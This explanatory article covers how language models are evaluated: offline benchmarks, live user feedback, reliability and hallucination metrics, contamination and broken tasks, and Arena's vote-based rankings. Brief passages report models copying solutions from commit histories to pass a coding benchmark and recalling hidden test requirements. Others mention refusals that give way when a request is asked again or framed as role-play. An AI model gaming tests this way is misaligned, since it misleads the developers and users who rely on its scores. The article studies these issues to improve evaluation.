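# Measuring Language Models by Real Use and by Benchmarks

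## The two ways of measuring, and how they arose

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People use services that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, for questions about law, medicine, software and much else. There are two main ways to measure how capable a model is. In offline evaluation, researchers test the model on a benchmark, which is a standard set of stored tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and compare its score with those of other models. They do this before the model's release or separately from it. In live evaluation, a developer lets the public use the model and studies the new requests people make, which replies they prefer, what they complain about and what they get done. The two methods can give different results for the same model, partly because "capability" covers several different things.

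### A rental dispute, measured twice

A benchmark can pose a tenant's eviction problem as a question with a known answer. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,853 yes/no questions on housing law across the US states and territories. One asks whether a landlord can evict a tenant for endangering property, which includes keeping a pet capable of causing damage. Each question applies to a particular jurisdiction and comes with the correct answer and the statutes that support it. Legally trained researchers and students had already worked out the answers for a public database on evictions by searching each jurisdiction's law. Their answers are the ground truth, so a program can score the model without further judgment by counting how often its yes or no matches theirs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got about 72% right when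 a search program gave it statutes to read, roughly 24 percentage points more than when it answered unaided.

Preparing the dataset removed some of the difficulty of real legal questions. The researchers dropped the original database's free-response questions because longer answers are hard to grade, and they split questions with several correct options into separate yes/no items. The average question in the finished set is about a dozen words long. Zheng and colleagues concede that their questions may not realistically reflect what people ask about the law.

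Now suppose the tenant types her problem into a chat service. She might write that the landlord has texted her to leave within three days because of the dog and that the lease does not mention pets, then ask what she should do. She has not named her state, she is asking two or three questions in one, and there is no answer key. Measurement starts with her reaction. She may press a thumbs-down button or, on a site that shows replies from two models side by side, vote for the better one. Such deliberate judgments are explicit feedback. She may instead copy a paragraph into a letter, rephrase the question or close the window. This behaviour is implicit feedback, from which analysts can try to infer a judgment.

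Her reaction concerns a real problem that she described in her own words, something no yes/no item can offer. But she asked because she did not know the law, so she could easily give a thumbs-up to a wrong reply that was confident and sympathetic, and she might not give one to a correct reply with bad news. Closing the window is even harder to interpret, because people leave both when they are satisfied and when they have given up.

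### Four meanings of capability

People use "capability" to mean what a model can do at its best, what it usually does, how much people like its replies, or what people achieve with its help. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The gap between best and usual performance is easiest to see in agents, models that work through a task in several steps using tools. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and let each agent try each task 20 times. A program then checked whether the agent had changed the right records and no others. Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, succeeded in 51.70% of its attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 10.93%. The 11% figure is more useful than the 89%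 for deciding whether to put the model in charge of refunds, because it measures how consistently the model succeeds rather than whether it can succeed at all.

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently a model completes each task. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. If Qwen3.8-27B had the same 51.7% chance of success on every task, it would solve practically all of them at least once in 20 attempts and practically none of them all 20 times. The real figures are less extreme because the model almost always completes some tasks and almost never completes others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.50%, less than 15 points higher than Qwen, but it completed 47.53% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, more than four times Qwen's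 share.

Even the best of 20 attempts doesn't show the most a model can do, because results also depend on the harness, which is the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and settings. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored about 33% on a benchmark of software repairs with a simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger text budgets and let them submit repeatedly, but still treats its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate strategies might do better.

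*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows an older distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording confused her. Neither that failure nor a single success would prove whether she has the capacity. Similarly, a model's test score is always evidence about its performance, and any claim about the best it can do needs further argument.

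Usual performance needs measures of its own. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve such measures, including whether an agent copes with a reworded instruction and whether its stated confidence matches its success rate. They measure consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. This gives 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. Consistent failure scores 1 because they wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, and Li and colleagues' results, which include newer models, suggest that the gap remains.

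Preference is a judgment about replies, and for some requests it is the right standard. If the tenant wants a letter that sounds firm without being rude, her opinion of the draft is a better measure than any answer key. But whether she keeps the flat depends on the model and also on what she thought to tell it, whether she understood the advice and whether she acted on it. A model might answer questions about eviction law accurately and still leave her no better off. Test scores and user ratings therefore can't establish whether a model improves outcomes. That requires comparing what happened to people who had the model's help with what happened to people who did not.

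### Where the questions come from and who decides the score

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluations by whether their questions are fixed or live, and by whether their scores are based on ground truth or on human preference, real or approximated. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues also created Arena (first called Chatbot Arena, later LMArena), a public site where users send requests to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, a tie, or both being bad.

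| | Scored by ground truth | Scored by preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed questions** | MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | MT-Bench: stored open-ended questions, with GPT-4 approximating human judgment |
| **Live questions** | Codeforces: new problems from regular programming contests | Arena: users' own requests and votes |

The rental dispute could go in any of the four cells. Written as a yes/no question, it belongs with MMLU. Researchers could also store the tenant's actual message and have an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares other models' replies) choose between two answers to it, as in MT-Bench. Lawyers could write new questions, with answers, about an eviction law that passed last week. This would resemble Codeforces, where the questions are new but don't come from the model's users. The tenant could also take her problem to Arena.

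Chiang and colleagues grant that fixed tests with answer keys are cheap to run and reproducible, which helps explain why they are the most common kind. They object that the questions are not open-ended, that test material can enter a model's training data over time (contamination), and that many complex tasks have no definitive answer. These are good objections, but some can be addressed without Arena. Using new contest problems reduces the risk of contamination while keeping the answer key, and MT-Bench handles open-ended tasks with a fixed set of questions. Unlike these alternatives, Arena has the person who makes a request also judge the replies. Whether that is a strength depends on how well the person can judge.

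The table does not cover what people achieve or the behaviour of users who never vote. An evaluation can also span more than one cell. In a pilot called ARIA, the US standards agency NIST (2025) combined model testing, red teaming (in which testers try to provoke failures) and field testing. It used both expert annotators' judgments and the perceptions of the people who tried the systems.

### From exam questions to public releases

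Academic test sets came first, but they kept saturating, meaning that leading models scored so high that the tests no longer separated them. Researchers introduced GLUE, a collection of language tasks, in 2018, and within a year the top models scored above the human level. The same happened to SuperGLUE, its harder successor, in about the same time. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) responded in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* with MMLU, a much broader test of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One law question asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a no-trespassing sign, drives up to a hermit's house and sets off an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The model picks one of four options. Hendrycks and colleagues chose that format because free text is "notoriously difficult to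 evaluate" and has no standard metric. GPT-3, the strongest OpenAI model they tested, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing and an estimated expert level of about 89.8%.

Meta took the other route in August 2022, when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. The announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), argues that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation in the lab, and that paid annotators do not reflect the diversity of the real world. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say why they disliked it. Within days Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of participants had given feedback. Users flagged 0.11% of messages as inappropriate and 1.36% as nonsense. Meta planned to keep improving the bot with this data, but the bot did not learn during conversations. The technical paper, also titled *BlenderBot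 3* (2022), explains that training would take place in successive large batches.

The demo yielded more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, which Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used to build a successor. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, up from 85.3%. But the data were noisy. About 30% of participants had sent toxic messages or tried to trick the bot, and paid raters judged 53% of the replies that users had flagged as nonsensical to be good. Replies with a thumbs-up scored higher than replies with no feedback, 89.7% against 82.5%, so users' clicks carried some information, though not much per click.

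ChatGPT followed in November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it was releasing the model "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", and hoped to hear about problems it didn't already know of. It was especially interested in harmful replies that could arise in ordinary use, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

Meta and OpenAI had each released a single model to find its faults, but the university researchers who launched Arena on 24 April 2023 wanted to rank many models. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) argue that open-ended replies are very hard to score by program, so people usually have to compare them. They wanted a system that could place a new model after relatively few trials and put all the models in a single order. The first leaderboard used a rating method from chess to rank nine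 models from about 4,700 votes, and the team's own model, Vicuna, came first. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

### How training turns judgments into rewards

Developers use judgments of replies to build models as well as to measure them. Training starts with text alone. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. This repeats across an enormous body of writing; Hendrycks and colleagues mention all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. The model learns language and a great deal of knowledge this way, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. It might continue a question about eviction with more questions about eviction instead of answering it.

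Further training changes that. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a separate model that estimates how highly people would rate a reply and gives the estimate as a number, called a reward signal. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

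Reward signals can also come from ground truth. Li and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 1 when a finished task passed every check and 0 when it failed any. Training on that signal raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on their benchmark from 51.70% to 60.78%. Developers can also derive the reward from users' votes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so that the same feedback both measures and trains the model. Whatever the source, the model learns to produce what is rewarded, including things nobody meant to reward. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" and attributed the model's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive.

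## How a fixed benchmark produces a score

Even when the correct answers are fixed in advance, a benchmark score depends on decisions about which tasks to include, how to present them to the model, how many attempts to allow, and how to grade and average the results.

### From tasks to an average

SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test that developers routinely quoted when they released new models, illustrates the first steps. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each starts from a reported problem that the project's programmers have already fixed. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model receives the original report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its changes.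 Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

A prompt's wording matters most when the right behaviour depends on what the user seems to want. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) point out in *SSP-Bench* that rewording a maths problem doesn't change its answer, whereas paraphrasing a harmful request or framing it as role-play can change how a model responds.

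The rules of the test can affect the score even more. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 puzzles, each a short, paradoxical story with a hidden explanation. When the models had to answer at once, all six scored 0%. When they had 20 turns, and could use each one to ask a yes/no question or attempt an answer, they scored between 4.3% and 30.4%. The two set-ups measure different things, so neither result is the "true" score on those puzzles.

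How a reply is marked depends on the kind of reply the task calls for. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers most of the marking methods. For short open answers, an LLM judge checks whether the reply matches the stored one. For questions about long documents, a judge gives credit only if the reply meets every criterion on a list. For one coding test, the firm combines automatic tests with a judge, and a code change that fails any essential check scores zero.

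The last step is to average the results over tasks and then, for a composite score, over benchmarks. Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, giving a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A set of 91 long office projects makes up 15% of the total and a set of 657 automation tasks makes up 5%, so one office project counts about 22 times as much as one automation task. That may be sensible because the projects are much longer, but the weighting is a judgment, and different weights could reorder models that are a point or two apart.

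### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a model passes a proportion *p* of *n* tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the benchmark represents, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is roughly how far the measured score typically falls from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 3.5 points, so the result is compatible with a true score from 76.5% to 83.5%.

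Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Several of the hardest current benchmarks have wide margins because they contain few tasks, each of which takes experts a long time to write.

| Benchmark in the Intelligence Index | Tasks | Attempts at each | 95% margin for a score of 50% on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond: expert-level questions | 1,000 | 1 | ±3.1 points |
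| GDP.pdf: reasoning over long documents | 100 | 5 | ±9.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: command-line work | 66 | 3 | ±12.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset: research-level physics | 40 | 5 | ±15.5 points |

Repeating each task reduces only part of the error. Let *pᵢ* be the model's chance of solving task *i*, *V* the variance of those chances across tasks, and *M* the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). With *k* attempts at each task, the standard error is √((*V* + *M*/*k*)/*n*). Since *V* + *M* equals *p*(1 − *p*), this reduces to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) when *k* is 1. More attempts shrink *M*/*k*, the part due to the model's own inconsistency, but do not change *V*. If a model always solves half of the 40 physics problems and never solves the rest, *M* is zero and repeating the test would not narrow the margin.

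Comparing two models is a better use of a small test than measuring one, provided the comparison goes item by item. Say model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 385, a gap of 3 points. If the two had taken separate tests of 500 tasks, the margin on the gap would be about 5.1 points, and A's lead could easily be luck. But they took the same test. Suppose both solved 370 of the tasks and both failed 85. Those 455 tasks say nothing about which model is better. The evidence is in the other 45, of which A alone solved 30 and B alone solved 15. The standard error of the gap is now

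√((45/500 − (15/500)²)/500)

which is about 1.3 points, for a margin of 2.6. The same 3-point lead is now larger than its margin. The gain comes from tasks that are hard or easy for both models, whose effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It would disappear if the models' successes were unrelated, in which case they would disagree on about 169 tasks rather than 45.

None of these formulas accounts for mistakes in the benchmark itself. A wrong answer key biases the score in the same direction every time, and allowing more attempts doesn't correct it.

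### What an answer key catches

Users like the tenant often can't tell a model's knowledge from its guesses. An answer key can separate the two, but only if a wrong answer scores lower than no answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses at all of them and gets five right. The second model scores higher on plain accuracy, 65% to 60%, even though it also gave 35 false answers.

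AA-Omniscience penalises those false answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it as a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The current version has 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly.
- The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and is neutral about declining.
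- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

In the example above, the guesser has a net score of 30 and a hallucination rate of 100%, and the other model has 60 and 0%.

The strongest models of late 2026 still guess often. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Fable 5.2 led with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Its high accuracy gave it the best net score even though it often guessed.

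A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. The third-lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a model could reach 0% by declining every question. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, the figure given in Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its launch. For the tenant, a model that declines questions it can't answer might be more useful than one that answers slightly more legal questions correctly. The Intelligence Index, however, gives accuracy twice the weight it gives to avoiding hallucination.

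Expert subjects have the same problem even when the model isn't guessing. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 science questions on which people with PhDs in the field score 65%. Skilled, motivated people from outside the field score 34% with web access, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A casual user's thumbs-up on an answer to such a question is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

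Answer keys also let researchers measure skills that few users ask for. A day's chat traffic might include few requests for research-level physics, and fewer still from someone able to judge the answer, but a benchmark such as CritPt can consist entirely of such problems. Measuring these skills matters for safety as well as prestige. OpenAI, for example, tracks coding benchmarks partly because its rules for releasing models depend on what the models can do.

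### Contaminated and faulty tasks

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers during training can score points by recalling them. SWE-bench Verified always carried this risk, because its problems and their fixes are in public code repositories that AI developers use as training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other AI developers to do the same.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the reference fix, so a separate judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models had memorized some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, reproduced the problem description and the exact code change, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original file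 word for word.

Memory of this kind proves exposure, and OpenAI also found signs that exposed models were more likely to succeed. It is much less clear how many points exposure added to any model's score. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

Progress was slow partly because many of the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to choose the same name. In another, the description covers only one bug, but the tests cover three.

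The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked them because a strong model struggled with them, so one would expect to find more faults there than in the rest of the benchmark. The audit found about 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the tasks it skipped may contain more. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated with some confidence.

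Faults and contamination make each other worse. If a task's tests require a name that its description doesn't give, the task is nearly impossible for a model that hasn't seen the answer but easy for one that remembers it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and identified the software release that had introduced the parameter.

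OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after a similar audit. Reviewers judged 249 of the test's 731 public tasks to be broken, a mostly automated check found 200, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. By then the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored about 70%, so the leading model must have been passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Others had hidden requirements that the model must have guessed or already known.

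A model can cheat on a benchmark without having seen the answers in training. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's retraction because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The harness gave the models access to the answers, so better filtering of training data would not have prevented the copying.

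Benchmark makers can keep questions secret to stop models from memorising them, and a benchmark that publishes some questions and holds back others can also test for leaks. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, with the public questions very slightly harder. If models had memorised the public questions, they should have done better on them. But outsiders can't inspect the private questions for the kind of faults that OpenAI found.

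### Saturation

Good questions also become less useful once most models answer them correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index as saturated, months after including it in the January edition. It also cut the saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. Scores from before and after such a revision aren't comparable.

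Saturation can hide a real decline in safety. Deniz and colleagues found that on common safety tests the average model scored at least 99% in one collection and 97.5% in another. They then wrote new harmful prompts based on documented incidents and tested Google's Gemma 3 family on them. The smallest model behaved safely on 93.8% of the prompts and the largest on 85.5%, a drop of 8.3 points. The old tests had shown a negligible difference of 1.1 points.

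They also measure how much a question can contribute to a ranking. If a share *p* of models pass it, its power to separate them is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks when half of them pass and falls to zero when all pass or all fail. A benchmark can therefore saturate below 100%. If 82 of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are practically unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge can reach at most around 84%, and a score of 80.9% leaves very little room for a better model to score higher.

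### Whether the test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A benchmark can be secret, accurate and difficult and still lack it. For example, SWE-bench Verified looks realistic, but a score of 60% doesn't necessarily mean that the model can resolve 60% of real software issues.

Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, tested that reading on three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed fixes by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes on a second review. Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's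 conventions, and some broke other parts of the software or failed to solve the problem. The result means that passing the tests is not the same as resolving the issue. It doesn't mean that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had only one try and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments.

Averaging can also make a score less valid by combining abilities that should be measured separately. Deniz and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare a ranking of models from nine established safety tests with a ranking from their newly generated prompts. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of models, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when they agree on none. Here it was −0.016. Seven of the nine tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two measured whether its output contains harmful language, and models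 that did well on those two tended to do worse on the new prompts. When those two were removed, tau rose to 0.670, meaning the rankings agreed on about five pairs in six.

The refusal tests match the new prompts better, as expected, because the new prompts also measure refusal. The disagreement alone doesn't establish which ranking is right. But anyone who chose between two models by their overall "safety" scores would have done no better than chance at picking the one that refuses more reliably.

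### The tested system and the one people use

Researchers normally test a model through its API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. Most people instead use a chat website, where the company adds instructions, moderation and search tools. The difference could matter even when the underlying model is the same.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT on 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety. They put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through the logged-out ChatGPT website, with web search on and off, three times in each condition. They collected all 4,812 responses within a week.

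| Share of answers correct | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

With about 200 questions in each test, gaps of 2 or 3 points would normally be too small to distinguish from noise. The analysis compared answers to the same question, which narrows the error as described above. Without search, the difference was significant on SafetyBench and borderline on BBQ. Search lowered accuracy in every case, and it lowered the API's accuracy on SafetyBench so much that the website scored higher, so no fixed correction would turn an API score into a website score.

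The cited sources differed between the API and the website far more than the scores did. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared in both. Repeating a question also often changed the answer. On BBQ, the website with search did not give the same answer all three times for 21.2% of questions. Randomness therefore explains some of the difference between the two systems, but not all of it, because their answers differed from each other more often than either system's answers differed between repeats.

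Encarnación and colleagues also argue that a refusal is useless as a safeguard if asking again gets round it. The reasoning is sound, but they recorded only six refusals, on four questions, so their data are weak evidence of how often this happens. The study covers one model family and two multiple-choice tests. A logged-in user with saved memories may well be using a third version of the system.

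*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a position paper by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), argues that what people experience depends on the model, its harness and the setting in which they use it. For example, two hospitals might run the same model, but one passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to it, while the other makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The two systems would behave differently, and no test of the model alone could distinguish them.

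An audit published in May 2026 covered ten influential benchmarks for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people want from it, and one test of LLM judges as a control. Two outside coders read the papers and documentation for each benchmark. They rated it 0, 1 or 2 on eight qualities of an interaction, such as whether it scores a model's handling of vague requests or its memory of what a user said earlier, and agreed on 92% of their ratings. None of the eleven measured whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by citing sources or flagging uncertainty. Only one got even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the model reaches its answer. The ten included Arena and WildBench, which is built from real chat logs, so using live questions and real users doesn't by itself ensure that a benchmark measures these qualities.

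The audit shows what these benchmarks score but doesn't measure how well models do on the qualities the benchmarks omit. It also leaves out many tests, including AA-Omniscience, which rewards a model for declining to answer when it doesn't know, a behavior close to flagging uncertainty. A second experiment suggests that the missing qualities would be hard to infer from a model's other scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three leading models with four sets of instructions, ranging from those for a plain chatbot to those explicitly telling the model to help users verify its answers. Coders then rated 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. The verification instructions raised one model to the top of the scale for helping users check its work but made no measurable difference to another.

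## How users' votes become a ranking

Arena's scores come from a statistical model that turns millions of users' votes into one number for each language model.

### From prompt to counted vote

A visitor to Arena can type any request. The site picks two models, hides their names and shows their replies side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before pressing one of four buttons: the left reply is better, the right reply is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. In another mode, users choose the two models themselves, but the site leaves those votes out of the ranking. Someone who knows which company's model wrote a reply may vote based on the company's reputation.

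Users often vote without picking a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million anonymous comparisons from May 2023 to August 2024. Users called 18.7% of them ties and said both replies were bad in another 17.0%.

Arena also discards some votes before it computes scores, using filters described in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It limits how many votes it keeps for the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is replying, for example by asking its name. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

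Detecting careless voters is difficult. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues described an early method that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 suspect users, who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, and 25 normal users. At its stricter setting, it caught 13 of the suspect users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

### Turning wins into scores

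Arena computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength so that differences in strength predict who wins. If model A has a score of *a* and model B a score of *b*, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a decisive vote. A 400-point lead gives the higher-scoring model odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. A 100-point lead gives it about a 64% chance, and a 13-point lead about 52%.

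Arena estimates the models' scores from the votes by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 decisive votes against B, the best-fitting chance of A winning is 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points.

A third model can make the results inconsistent. Suppose B also wins 64 of 100 votes against a model C. The formula then implies that A leads C by 200 points and should win 76% of their votes. If A wins only 70 of 100, no set of scores fits all three results. Maximum likelihood puts A 83 points above B and B 83 points above C, which predicts win rates of 62%, 62% and 72%. These predictions differ slightly from each result, but they match each model's total number of wins, including A's 134.

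Fitting all the results together also lets Arena compare models that have rarely or never been paired, through the opponents they share. Arena needs this because it ranks so many models. Its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and about 9.2 million votes, an average of only about 100 votes for each of the almost 91,000 possible pairs.

Ties complicate the meaning of a lead because Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and 30% of the votes between them are ties. A's wins plus half the ties should come to 64% of all votes, so A wins 49% and loses 21%. A therefore wins 70% of the decisive votes. A 100-point lead would mean winning exactly 64% of the decisive votes only if the fit left ties out. Arena also publishes a ranking fitted this way. In late 2026, first and tenth place were 36 points apart in that ranking and 29 points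 apart in the standard one.

The formula has no outcome for "both are bad". Arena can treat such a vote as a tie or leave it out, but either way the score doesn't reflect that neither reply was good enough.

### Why Arena stopped using Elo

The chess method behind Arena's first leaderboard is called Elo. It uses the same formula to predict a result, but it updates the scores after every game:

new score = old score + *K* × (result − predicted chance)

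The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls how far a single game can move a score. If *K* is 20, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a loss. Recent games therefore count more than old ones, and the same games in a different order produce different final scores.

This suits chess players, whose ability changes over the years. In December 2023, the Arena team said it suited Arena less well because they had the complete record of votes and most of the models did not change. The Elo scores had varied so much that the team was already shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. Switching to this method hardly changed the ranking, but it gave more accurate margins of error.

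*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) states the advantage more formally. If a model has a true strength, a score fitted to all the votes converges on that strength as votes accumulate, and an Elo-style score does not. A model might not have one if a company changes it without changing its name, so Arena began to score dated versions separately. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1,201 and its June version 1,152. That gap was hard to interpret because Arena had retired the March version when the June one arrived, and the two versions had faced different voters and opponents. The team put the March version back online, and it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes.

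Voters could also change over time. Chen and colleagues tested this on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not trend up or down, which supports pooling votes from different months. The evidence for 2023 is weaker because the share fell during the first months, when Arena had few votes and few models.

### Which models meet, and how much each vote counts

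Arena decides which models to pair, and it has changed its policy several times. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues proposed favouring the pairs whose results were most uncertain. In their simulation, this reduced the votes needed to estimate every pair's win rate to a given precision from 6,800 to 4,400, but reduced the votes needed to estimate the models' scores only from 17,200 to 16,400. An earlier policy from LMArena gave a new model five times the standard weight in the draw until it had 3,000 votes, and the top ten models three times the standard weight. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, typically gives all public models an equal chance, with some adjustments, and requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard.

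Unequal pairing can distort the scores. In the example with three models, suppose A and C had met 900 times instead of 100, with A still winning 70%. The fit would give that result more weight, and A's lead over B would shrink from 83 points to 75, although no pair's win rate had changed.

Arena corrects for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of how often its pair appears. Each vote between A and C would count one-ninth as much as the others, and the lead would return to 83 points. But a few votes on a rare pair can then strongly affect the scores, which widens the margins of error. Arena maintains that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it draws the pairs. This is a fair claim about the mix of opponents, but reweighting can't correct for a change in who votes or what they ask.

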